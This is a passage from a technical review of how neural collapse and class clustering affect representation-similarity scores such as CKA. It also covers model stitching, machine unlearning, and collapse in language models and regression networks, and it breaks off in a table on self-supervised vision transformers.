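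AlexNet networks trained on ImageNet showed a different pattern near the output. Consistency was lowest, at 62%, in fc6, the first fully connected layer, but it was 84% in the last hidden layer. The neuron-matching studies also found some recovery in late layers. Kapoor and colleagues, however, found that agreement fell with depth in all four of their architectures, whether they paired neurons or used a rotation or a linear map. But they compared convolutional layers, so their results do not show what happens in the layer that feeds the classifier.

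It is not clear why AlexNet recovers and All-CNN-C does not. The AlexNet networks were trained with dropout, 50 times as much weight decay, and a much larger dataset. The final layer of All-CNN-C also has only ten channels, one for each class, which makes it more like an output layer than a last hidden layer.

### Agreement about classes and about pictures

Mehrer and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer grouped pictures by class, using

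clustering index = (between − within) / (between + within),

where "between" is the average distance between pictures of different classes and "within" is the average distance between pictures of the same class. Across the layers of All-CNN-C, the correlation between this index and consistency was −0.92. The more a layer clustered by class, the less the networks agreed about it.

Neural collapse seems to predict the opposite. In a fully collapsed layer, a table of ordinary (Euclidean) distances between pictures would contain zero for every pair from the same class and a single larger value for every other pair. Every network would have the same table, up to scale, so consistency would be 100%.

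To find out where the disagreement came from, Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations of each class and compared only the distances between the ten class means. These are the results for the final layer of All-CNN-C:

| Distance | Consistency of class means | Consistency of individual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation distance | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The networks arranged the classes in largely the same way and differed mainly in where they placed individual pictures within each class. When the researchers used only distances between pictures of the same class, consistency fell with depth about as much as it had for the full table of distances. The class means were highly consistent across networks, and averaging alone does not explain this, because means of randomly chosen groups of pictures were significantly less consistent.

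This split resolves most of the conflict. Training rewards a network for separating frogs from trucks, but puts little pressure on which frogs end up close together. Two networks can therefore place the average frog in the same position relative to the other classes but arrange the individual frogs differently. As long as the clusters have some width, those differences affect every distance in the table, including the distances from frogs to trucks. Mehrer and colleagues used test pictures, which form much looser clusters than training pictures, so the differences could be larger.

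Correlation distance probably adds to the disagreement, because it can change when a layer's activations rotate, even if the rotation does not affect the classifier. Subtracting the average activation vector before measuring the distances raised consistency slightly. The networks agreed much more under Euclidean distance, which rotation does not change. But Mehrer and colleagues point out that Euclidean distance is sensitive to the overall size of the activations, which can hide finer differences.

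Complete neural collapse would make all 45 distances between the ten class means equal, leaving no variation to correlate. A consistency of 0.88 therefore means that the spacing was still uneven and that the same classes tended to be closer together in each network.

The correlation of −0.92 compares layers at different depths, which differ in many other ways, so it does not show that clustering causes disagreement. Mehrer and colleagues' dropout experiment is a better test because it compares the same late layer across networks trained with different amounts of dropout. More dropout made the classes cluster more tightly. Consistency in the final layer also rose, from 44% without dropout to 65% when training switched off 60% of the units. Above 60%, clustering kept increasing but consistency fell, and at 80% dropout the consistency of the class means had fallen to 0.74. Tighter clusters increased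 agreement between networks only while the networks still agreed on the positions of the class means.

How much networks disagree within classes also depends on the score and the networks. Kornblith and colleagues calculated CKA separately for the pictures in each CIFAR-10 class, using ten-layer networks with different starting weights. The average was similar to CKA for all the pictures, so those networks agreed on more than which class each picture belonged to. CKA may show less disagreement here than other scores because it gives most weight to the strongest differences between pictures in a class. *Dogs aren’t Cars* compares different architectures and reports that limiting the pictures to dog breeds reveals disagreements that don't show up in CKA when the pictures cover many categories.

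### Differences that remain after collapse

Mehrer and colleagues did not check whether their networks had reached neural collapse. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) trained five fully connected networks on MNIST until the NC1 measure fell below 0.01, then tested whether they could still tell the networks apart.

For each pair of networks, they found the rotation that best aligned the last hidden layers, though an error of about 13% remained. They used this rotation to attach the first network's classifier to the second network's activations, and recorded the classifier's average scores for the pictures of each digit. The resulting ten-by-ten table served as a fingerprint of the first network. They made two fingerprints for each pair, each from a different set of 1,000 pictures. After subtracting the average fingerprint for the second network, they correctly identified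 the first network from the two fingerprints in all 20 ordered pairs.

This test is limited because it uses only five small networks and an easy dataset. The fingerprints are averages over all pictures of a digit, so where individual pictures lie within a class can't fully explain the differences between the networks. Networks that have collapsed by the usual measure can still differ slightly in how they treat whole classes.

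Training order, like starting weights, can also cause lasting differences between networks. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST from the same starting weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other did the reverse. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

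In 16 of the 20 pairs, the two networks reached accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, both at 97% or higher. At that point, their average CKA over the second convolutional layer and the last hidden layer was 0.86, and they gave different labels to about 3% of the test pictures. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for longer, the average CKA was 0.81 after 50,000 updates on the shared data, so the difference between the networks had not faded.

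Mutlu also fitted linear probes to the last hidden layers. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the two networks' probes differed in accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points on average, so a gap in CKA does not necessarily mean that one network has lost information about the classes. The networks were trained without weight decay, which makes collapse unlikely according to Zhao and colleagues' results. Networks that do collapse might lose more traces of their early training.

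### When the agreement forms

Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all of the agreement between networks was already present after the first epoch, well before accuracy stopped improving. If networks became more alike because they approached the same solution to the task, agreement would be expected to grow throughout training. Mehrer and colleagues found that consistency in the final layer of All-CNN-C was high after the first epoch and then declined. Consistency and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.91 over the course of training.

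Kapoor and colleagues conclude that agreement comes mainly from the shared pictures and architecture, not from the solution the networks eventually reach. Agreement appears early in training, which supports this but doesn't rule out a role for the task. One epoch on ImageNet covers about 1.28 million labelled pictures, so the labels could already have shaped the network substantially by the end of it.

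Their comparison with untrained networks also shows that training matters most for late layers. When they aligned the layers by rotation, training raised average agreement by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second half. Early layers still end up more alike than late layers, but much more of their similarity exists before training.

The agreement in late layers also depends on the pictures used for the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on 17 sets of pictures that differed from the training data. The early layers stayed closely aligned, while the deeper ones diverged more as the pictures became less like those in ImageNet. A high score for two late layers on familiar pictures is therefore weak evidence that the networks would treat unfamiliar pictures alike.

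## How class clustering distorts similarity scores

CKA compares how two layers arrange the same pictures. If both layers cluster the pictures by class, they agree partly because they learned the same labels, so their score can be high even if the layers have little else in common. The CKA formula alone is enough to calculate how large this effect can be.

### Two fully collapsed networks

Suppose a layer has fully collapsed, so that the means of its C equally large classes form a simplex ETF. If each activation vector has length a, measured from the overall mean, the inner product of two pictures' vectors is

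a² if the pictures belong to the same class,

−a²/(C − 1) if they belong to different classes.

The table of inner products therefore depends only on the labels and on the scale a, which doesn't affect CKA. Two fully collapsed networks that learned the same labels, even random ones, have a CKA of exactly 1, however much their earlier layers differ.

For networks with different labels, consider all lists of numbers, one number per picture, that are constant within each class and add up to zero. Let P be the matrix that projects onto these lists, which are known as centred class indicators. The table of a collapsed layer is a multiple of P, and the squared entries of P add up to C − 1. So if one layer has collapsed onto C₁ classes and another onto C₂ classes of the same pictures,

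CKA = tr(P₁P₂) / √((C₁ − 1)(C₂ − 1)).

| Labels of the first network | Labels of the second network | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | The same ten classes | 1 |
| The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 | Their 20 broader groups | 0.44 |
| Ten classes | Two equal groups of those classes | 1/3 |
| Ten kinds of object | Day or night, equally common for every object | 0 |

In the third row, any list that is constant within the two groups is also constant within the ten classes, so P₁P₂ equals P₂. The trace of P₂ is 1, which gives a score of 1/√9. In the last row, the two sets of labels are unrelated, so the trace is 0.

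A low similarity score between late layers can also come from differences in the labels. Kornblith and colleagues found that late layers were dissimilar in networks trained on different datasets. The different labels alone could explain this, even if the networks had extracted much the same information from the images before sorting them into classes.

### Two half-collapsed networks

Real networks collapse only partly, especially on test pictures. To calculate CKA for them, split each layer's variation into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Let λ_i be the variance along component i of the first layer, and u_i the list of the pictures' positions along it, scaled to length 1. Let κ_j and v_j be the same for the second layer. As *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* sets out,

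CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i κ_j (u_i · v_j)² / √(Σ_i λ_i² × Σ_j κ_j²).

Suppose two networks have learned the same ten classes and each layer has a total variance of 1. Half of it separates the classes, in the same way in both networks. Ten class means differ along nine directions, so each of these has a variance of 1/18. The other half lies within classes, spread evenly over 50 directions with a variance of 1/100 each, and none of these 50 has a counterpart in the other network. Then

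- the shared directions contribute 9 × (1/18)² = 0.0278
- the unshared directions contribute 50 × (1/100)² = 0.0050
- CKA = 0.0278 / (0.0278 + 0.0050) = 0.85.

If we subtract each class's mean from its pictures in both networks, only the unshared directions remain, and CKA drops to 0. The score of 0.85 came entirely from the classes. Repeating the calculation with other amounts of clustering gives:

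| Within-class share of variance | CKA | CKA after subtracting class means |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.06 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.998 | 0 |

Two networks could therefore seem to become more alike from layer to layer only because both cluster more by class. At a share of 20%, the threshold below which Rangamani and colleagues counted a layer as collapsed, CKA can reflect little besides the classes.

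Class differences also dominate the score only if the within-class variance is spread over enough directions that none is stronger than the class differences. If it all lay along one direction instead of 50, CKA for the half-collapsed networks would be 0.1.

The example is a worst case, because real networks usually share some within-class structure. In the ten-layer networks of Kornblith and colleagues, CKA within classes was about as high as CKA for all pictures. But the calculation shows that the overall score can be high even without shared within-class structure.

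### Blocks of similar layers

The same thing can happen within a single network. If several successive layers have fully collapsed, CKA between any two of them is 1. Partial collapse has nearly the same effect. Under the same assumptions as before, two successive layers with within-class shares of 28% and 16% would score 0.98 even if the within-class differences in the second layer were all unrelated to those in the first.

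Researchers often draw CKA between all pairs of layers as a heat map, where a run of similar layers shows up as a bright square. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) treats high similarity among late layers as evidence that they refine features only to a limited extent, though it cautions that such layers need not simply copy their input. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the late layers formed a plateau of high similarity, which Jiang et al. interpret as a sign of redundant layers. On ImageNet, similarity fell quickly with the distance between layers. Shared class structure could explain part of the CIFAR-10 plateau, since a network can usually fit that dataset's ten classes much more closely than ImageNet's 1,000.

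Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity of two layers by taking the cosine between each picture's activation vectors in those layers and averaging over pictures. This measure avoids comparisons between pictures, and in their transformers it followed the same trend as CKA. Class clustering still affects it, because in two collapsed layers every vector equals its class mean, so the cosine is 1 if the class means point in the same directions in both layers.

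The best-studied blocks had a different cause. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* found them in ResNets that were large relative to their training set. Smaller networks also developed them when trained on less data. Linear probe accuracy improved little inside a block, and deleting some of its layers hardly changed the network's accuracy, so these layers seemed partly redundant. In every layer of a block, a single principal component accounted for most of the variance, and removing it almost erased the block from the heat map.

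That component cannot represent ten evenly spaced classes, which need nine equally strong directions. It also differed between networks with different starting weights, whereas shared class structure should make their layers similar. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced it to a small group of images that share a simple feature, such as background colour. These images had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. They produced much larger activations than other images, and plain blue or plain white images produced even larger ones.

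When Nguyen and colleagues left the most dominant 10% of pictures out of the comparison, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough. They also prevented blocks from forming by penalising any principal component that accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance, and this did not reduce accuracy.

A bright square on a heat map can come from class clustering, from a few unusual images that dominate the score, or from layers that really do change little. To tell these apart, an experimenter can remove the class means, then the dominant images, and see which step, if either, makes the square disappear.

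### Changes that CKA misses or exaggerates

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity scores respond to changes that affect performance. They took the last layer of the language model BERT and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the weakest. They counted the change as detected once a score showed a larger difference between the altered and original layers than between two networks trained with different random seeds. To measure how much useful information had been lost by then, they used the accuracy of a linear probe that classified sentences as positive or negative, where guessing gives 50%.

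| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy, originally 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains between two layers after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. When both layers are scaled to a total variance of 1, the squared distance ranges from 0 for identical arrangements to 2 for unrelated ones. For the half-collapsed networks above, the squared distance is 1, which means that half of the variance is shared. CKA gives 0.85 for the same networks because it weights each shared direction by its squared variance, while the Procrustes distance weights it by its variance.

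The Procrustes distance is still not the best choice for every comparison. Ding and colleagues also correlated each score with differences in probe accuracy across layers and seeds. CKA did slightly better than Procrustes for language models and about as well for image classifiers. Weighted CCA was the most sensitive to deleted components but exaggerated the effect of random seeds. By this measure, layer 7 of one BERT network was closer to every other layer of the same network than to layer 7 of another. Neither CKA nor Procrustes predicted how accurately 100 ResNet-14 networks classified blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures, with rank correlations of 0.04 and 0.06.

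CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) shifted a layer's representations of some pictures in one direction and compared the result with the original layer. They derived the value CKA approaches as the distance grows. For a fully collapsed layer with ten classes, moving one class far from the others lowers CKA from 1 to 1/3, although the classes remain perfectly separable. In a real CIFAR-10 network, the score fell to about 0, while a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the pictures correctly in both versions. Moving just one of 10,000 pictures could have the same effect, but it had to move much further.

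Davari and colleagues then retrained a CIFAR-10 network to change its heat map while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all its layers similar or all dissimilar, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. They also produced heat maps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a sword. To make all the layers similar, the network had moved part of a single class away from the rest.

Ordinary training does not optimise for such heat maps, and Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to discredit CKA. But milder versions can arise unintentionally, as the pictures with blue backgrounds show. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the CKA between two networks that compute the same function can tend to 0 when one of them holds many duplicates of a feature. Noise that the network does not use can also lower the score, according to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the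 simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025).

### Comparing pictures within a class

The most direct way to remove the effect of class structure is to subtract the class means from the activations in both networks and recalculate CKA. If the score stays high, the networks also have similar variation within classes. If it drops, the first score came largely from differences between the class means.

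The second score also has weaknesses. In a tightly clustered layer, the remaining variation is small and the final classifier may not use it, so two networks can differ in this variation and still behave alike on their task. Calculating the score also requires labels and enough pictures. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that ordinary CKA approaches 1 when a layer has many more activations than there are pictures, even if the activations are random. For two unrelated random layers with p activations each and n pictures, the expected score is roughly p/(p + n). With 512 activations, that is 0.91 for 50 pictures and 0.05 for 10,000.

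Calculating CKA separately for each class is therefore risky when classes are small. Subtracting the class means, then pooling all the pictures, keeps the sample large, and a debiased version of CKA corrects the drift. For ordinary comparisons of ImageNet networks, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 pictures, ten from each class.

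### Changing the pictures or the networks

Test images form looser clusters than training images, so using them to compare layers reduces the effect of collapse. Some of the effect remains, because a network that classifies test images well must still separate them by class.

Pictures from unfamiliar classes are a stricter test, because the networks were not trained to group them by label. But two networks trained on the same classes may both place leopards near cats and buses near trucks, and their similarity would then come partly from the training labels. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 also still showed the blocks that Nguyen and colleagues studied when tested on CIFAR-100, and lost them only on very different images, such as microscope slides of tissue. A comparison should therefore include several kinds of unfamiliar picture.

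Training several networks from different random seeds shows how much a similarity score varies by chance. If networks trained with two methods differ no more than networks trained with the same method from different seeds, the score is no evidence that the method matters. Using more seeds does not reduce the effect of classes on the score, because every network learns the same labels. Differences between seeds can also matter. Among 100 BERT networks that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, Ding and colleagues found that less similar networks also tended to differ more in accuracy on unfamiliar sentences.

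### Removing similarity that comes from the pixels

Early layers have a different problem. Two pictures with similar pixels usually have similar activations in the first layers of any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, corrected for this in three steps:

1. They calculated the table of similarities between pictures for each layer, and the same table for the raw pixels.
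2. They used linear regression to find the multiple of the pixel table that best fitted each layer's table, and subtracted it.
3. They calculated CKA from what remained.

They compared the first layers of two pairs of networks. One pair had weights scrambled with random noise, and the other was an ImageNet network before and after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Ordinary CKA gave the scrambled pair a higher similarity score, 0.99 against 0.95. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuning pair 0.72. The comparison used only 20 images, so CKA's bias in small samples may account for part of the 0.99.

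In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether similarity scores could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs with scrambled weights. At the fourth of eight blocks, corrected CKA identified every trained pair, while ordinary CKA identified between none and 28%, depending on the scrambling method. From the fifth block on, both versions failed almost completely.

Deconfounded CKA is therefore useful mainly for early layers, and it leaves class structure in place. Two photographs of frogs may have very different pixels, so the correction doesn't remove their closeness in a late layer. Using a table of which pictures share a label in the same regression would remove only the part of the class structure in which all classes are equally far apart, whereas subtracting each class's mean removes all of it.

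### Joining two networks

Another approach tests whether one network can use the output of another's layer. In model stitching, an experimenter takes the early layers of one network and the late layers of another, freezes both, and trains a simple layer to connect them. If the combined network is about as accurate as the one that supplied the late layers, the two layers being compared are considered functionally similar. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) stresses that the connecting layer must be simple, because a powerful one could learn to turn any set of activations into any other.

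Stitching is unaffected by differences that the late layers do not use, such as duplicated features or irrelevant noise, but it is very sensitive to classes. The C class means of a collapsed layer form a simplex, and a linear stitching layer with biases can move the corners to any C points. It could send each class to the activation vector of one image from that class that the second network classifies correctly. The combined network would then label every image correctly, even if the two layers had nothing in common except the classes.

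Class clustering may help explain a result in *Model Stitching* (2023), by Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues. They used a connecting layer to join late layers of small ResNets to much earlier layers of other ResNets, and the combined networks still reached high accuracy. They suspect that the connecting layer produces activations that differ from those the second network normally receives but lead to the same answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that when the connecting layer is trained for accuracy, a layer can score as more similar to a different layer than to itself.

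One alternative is direct matching, which trains the connecting layer to reproduce the second network's activations at that point. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) considers this too strict, because it also penalises errors that would not affect the later layers. It proposes matching activations in every layer from the connection to the last hidden layer. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests a simpler check, which is to stitch from an untrained network as well. Any accuracy this reaches shows how much the connecting layer can learn by itself.

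### An example from machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of some training data from a network without retraining it from scratch. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses both neural collapse and CKA for this. To make a network forget a class, the method removes the direction of that class's weight vector from the last hidden layer. If the class means formed a simplex ETF before the removal, the means of the remaining classes still point in the directions of a smaller simplex ETF afterwards.

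They then prove that, under full collapse, the remaining classes have the same arrangement as in a network retrained without the forgotten class, up to rotation and scale. The proof depends on the same property that gives two collapsed networks a CKA of 1, so it would hold even if the two networks' earlier layers were completely different. It therefore cannot show that the unlearned network's earlier layers have forgotten anything, and the basic version of the method does not change those layers at all. An attack that used the activations to guess whether pictures of the forgotten class had been in the training set succeeded 56.7% of the time both before and after unlearning.

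A second version retrains the earlier layers, and Le and colleagues judge it partly by CKA with a retrained network. Their results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 include the original network, which had not unlearned anything:

| Compared with the retrained network | CKA, nine remaining classes | CKA, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Network after unlearning | 0.94 | 0.31 |

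The nine remaining classes give both networks a strong shared structure, so the score is close to 1. With images from only one class, there are no differences between class means to raise the score. But the two columns also differ because the retrained network was never trained on the forgotten class. On CIFAR-100, the original network scored 0.78 and 0.60, a much smaller gap.

The score for the remaining classes is still useful for detecting damage, since cruder unlearning methods that reduced accuracy on those classes scored between 0.77 and 0.84. A score of 0.98 is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the networks represent individual pictures similarly or only that both separate the same nine classes. Calculating CKA within one of the remaining classes would help to show which.

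Le and colleagues support the assumption of collapse by showing that the average angle between the classifier's weight vectors is close to the ideal. This is weak evidence because the average can be ideal even when the vectors are unevenly spaced. Measuring NC1 and the spread of the angles would better test whether the proof applies to their networks.

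## Language models, regression and training without labels

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from networks that sort pictures into labelled classes. Language models also end in a classifier, but it has tens of thousands of classes. Regression networks predict numbers, and some vision networks learn from pictures without labels. Late layers in these networks still tend to specialise in the task they were trained on, but outside image classification, a clear form of neural collapse appears mainly in regression.

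### Next-token prediction as classification

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token in its vocabulary is a class. The preceding text, or context, takes the place of the picture, and a linear classifier turns the last hidden layer's activation vector into a score for every token. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that this task breaks all four of the usual conditions for neural collapse:

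- **More classes than dimensions.** GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000. These numbers far exceed the number of activations in the last hidden layer, so the class means can't form a simplex ETF.
- **Very unequal classes.** In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a token occurs 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.
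- **Several valid next tokens.** Over half of the TinyStories sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continue with a comma.
- **Short training.** Most language models see their training text only a few times at most, and training stops long before the error reaches zero.

A language model can't reach zero loss when the same text can be followed by different tokens. If "Once upon a time" is followed by a comma with probability 0.75 and by one other token with probability 0.25, the average loss at that point can't fall below 0.56.

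Next-token prediction also works against tight clusters. Suppose a comma follows two contexts, with a probability of 75% after one and 99% after the other. A linear classifier can give different probabilities only if the activation vectors differ, so a model that predicts well has to keep the two contexts apart, even though they belong to the same class (the comma).

### Collapse in small language models

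Wu and Papyan trained 230 language models on TinyStories, with 29,233 tokens as classes. The models had 1 to 12 layers and 64 to 1,024 activations per layer, and most trained for between one and ten epochs. At the last hidden layer, the four regularities behaved differently:

- **NC1.** Within-class variation fell in larger models, especially wider ones, and with more training and stronger weight decay.
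- **NC2.** The class means became more equal in length. The angles between them became less even in larger models, although a measure that emphasises the closest pairs showed the means spreading out more evenly.
- **NC3.** The classifier's weights did not become better aligned with the class means as models grew.
- **NC4.** The classifier and the nearest class mean chose the same token more often in larger and longer-trained models.

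The NC1 result is less certain than it looks, because the measure behind it depends on scale. Wu and Papyan took Galanti and colleagues' measure of clustering and divided it again by the squared distance between the class means, to emphasise pairs that are hard to tell apart. With this extra division, multiplying every activation by ten divides the measure by 100. The class means also grew longer with width and training, which could account for part of the measure's fall. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that this kind of measure produced a false trend with model size, spanning two orders of magnitude, in an earlier version of the same work. The NC4 result does not have this problem, because rescaling doesn't change which mean is nearest.

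Wu and Papyan also compared 21 models that differed only in the order of their training text. Agreement with the nearest class mean accounted for 49% of the variation in loss on new text, and NC1 for 19%. Collapse is therefore correlated with better prediction even among models of the same size. However, these were small two-layer models trained for one epoch, and the correlation does not show that collapse improved their predictions.

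### Variation within tokens in pretrained models

Abrahao measured 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The study grouped tokens into ten broad categories and divided the variance one layer before the last into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance in 13 of the models |
|---|---|
| Different contexts followed by the same token | 79–91% |
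| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% |
| Different categories | 4–12% |

In the remaining model, GPT-2 XL, contexts followed by the same token still accounted for 69%, far above the 20% limit that Rangamani and colleagues used for a collapsed layer. The shares did not consistently rise or fall with model size, so these results are not evidence that larger models come closer to collapse.

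Longer training did not steadily tighten the clusters either. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to about 6%, then partly recovered in four of the six sizes studied. Prediction improved throughout, even while this coarse grouping weakened.

Abrahao also proves that some variation has to remain. Take a category of just two tokens, a and b. Let q be the average probability of a when the next token is one of the two, and I the information that the context gives about which it will be. If the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors has length at most R, the average squared distance D of the activation vectors from their mean satisfies

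D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R².

If both tokens are equally likely overall and the context almost determines the choice, I is close to 0.69, so D must be at least about 2.8/R². The whole category therefore cannot collapse to one point. Each token could still collapse to its own point, so the theorem does not explain the 79–91% of variance within single tokens. At least part of that variance arises because the model must give different probabilities in different contexts.

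Small transformers move towards collapse when each context has only one correct answer. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained them on artificial languages that meet this condition. In one language, 800 contexts each described a colour and a shape, and the answer was one of eight combinations, such as "red circle". Early in training, contexts that shared a colour or shape had similar activations. With enough training and a large enough model, this similarity faded and the eight answers approached equal spacing.

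This suggests that the task, rather than the transformer architecture, prevents collapse in ordinary language models. That conclusion agrees with the theorem of Súkeník and colleagues for deep transformers. The arrangement by answer was generally strongest near the output, while shared colours and shapes could remain visible in earlier layers.

### Middle layers and other language tasks

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 other tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

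Later studies found smaller gains and showed that they depend on how the activations are extracted. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* compared nine models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families on 24 text classification tasks. It tested the output of each layer and also activations inside the layer, including a normalised version that feeds the layer's second half. Average probe accuracy for the largest model in each family was:

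| Model | Output of last layer | Output at 60% depth | Normalised activations at 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% |

Across all nine models, moving to 60% depth raised accuracy by only about 0.5 points on average. Using the normalised activations at that depth raised it by 2.4 points. Comparing only layer outputs would therefore miss most of the gain.

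Which layer works best also depends on how a text's token vectors are combined. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, studied 25 mostly small text models. The best layer was in the first third of the model in 61% of runs that averaged the vectors of all tokens, but late in 67% of runs that used a single summary token. In their main comparison, choosing the best layer each time improved on the last layer by an average of 3 points.

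### Why the last layer often does worse

Skean and colleagues link the strength of middle layers to compression. They propose that these layers remove noise but keep the important information. In models that predict the next token, the activations for a text concentrate in a few directions around the middle of the network, then spread out again. BERT, which predicts hidden words using the text on both sides, shows much less of this compression.

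Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced this compression to a different source: the marker at the start of the text, whose activations grow thousands of times larger in the middle layers. If the squared length of the marker's activation vector is 99 times that of all other tokens combined, one direction must account for at least 99% of the total squared length. When they removed one early layer's contribution to this marker in Llama3 8B, the compression disappeared.

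One token thus causes most of the compression, much as a few pictures with unusual backgrounds produced the blocks in CKA heat maps. The compression does not mean the model clusters contexts by their next token. The marker's large activations change little from text to text, so they can't supply the features that make middle layers useful.

There is better evidence that the last layers turn towards next-token prediction. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) fitted probes to recover the previous token from a 12-layer transformer. The probe's loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the previous token became much harder to recover just before the output.

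Part of this change comes from converting information that earlier layers already contain into a form the model's classifier can use. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a fitted linear map could identify the model's final choice among roughly 100,000 tokens from the first layer about 20% of the time. The model's own classifier could identify almost nothing until the final phase. Jiang and colleagues shifted this conversion to earlier layers by applying the final classifier to every layer during training, which made predictions from the early layers more accurate.

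*FreeRet* (2025) offers a mathematical reason for the loss of other information. Training changes the last hidden layer only along combinations of the tokens' weight vectors, so the final step may suppress everything outside the directions those vectors span. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can easily span every direction in a layer with a few thousand activations, which would leave nothing to suppress, though training could still favour some directions over others.

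The last layer therefore most likely gives weaker results because it specialises in predicting the next token, without clustering tightly by token. The evidence is indirect, because Skean and colleagues did not measure clustering by next token in the layers they tested. The claim that late layers specialise also holds for language models, but neural collapse applies to them only weakly. The layers most useful for other tasks are often in the middle of the network rather than at the start.

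### Collapse without classes

A regression network predicts one or more numbers, such as a person's age from a photograph. Without classes there are no class means, so researchers need another way to separate relevant variation from the rest. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, use the number of target values, t. They find the t directions along which a layer's activations vary most and treat the variation in all other directions as noise:

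noise share = 1 − Tr(UᵀΣU) / Tr(Σ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and the columns of U are the t strongest directions. In a collapsed layer, four conditions hold:

1. The noise share is close to zero.
2. The remaining variation has a CKA close to 1 with the target values.
3. The next weights read mainly from the same t directions.
4. A linear map from the layer predicts the targets about as well as the whole network does.

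In a fully collapsed age predictor, all photographs would lie along a line in order of age. Photographs of two 40-year-olds would share a point, however different the people looked. The distances between points would follow the differences in age, whereas a classifier's class means are equally spaced.

Rangamani and Unal trained eight-layer fully connected networks to control simulated robots, and ResNets to predict either age from faces or speed and steering angle from driving scenes. In each case, the four conditions appeared together in several layers near the output, including the last. Earlier work by Andriopoulos and colleagues had described regression collapse only at the last layer.

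The number of directions can be smaller than the number of targets. In one dataset, the four targets were nearly identical measurements of how long the same computation took, and the late layers collapsed to one direction. In an artificial dataset with ten targets that depended on only two underlying quantities, the late layers collapsed to two directions.

As in classification, collapse depended on weight decay. Networks trained on the driving scenes with little or no weight decay had low training and test loss but did not collapse. In one experiment, too much weight decay produced collapsed layers but made the predictions worse.

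Collapse also distorts CKA here, because the collapsed layers of two networks that learned the same targets must have a high CKA with each other, whatever their earlier layers compute.

Neural collapse therefore also occurs in regression, in a modified form. Rangamani and Unal did not test their layers on new tasks, so their results provide little evidence about whether early layers are general. The best evidence that they are comes from Magill and colleagues' networks for electric potential, which also predicted a number and had general early layers and a specific last layer.

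### Vision networks trained without labels

A network can also learn from unlabelled pictures by solving a task built from the pictures themselves, such as filling in missing parts. Skean and colleagues compared five vision transformers by fitting probes for ImageNet classes to every layer:

| Network | Training task | Most accurate layers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Predict labels | Last |
| BEiT and MAE | Reconstruct hidden patches | Last |
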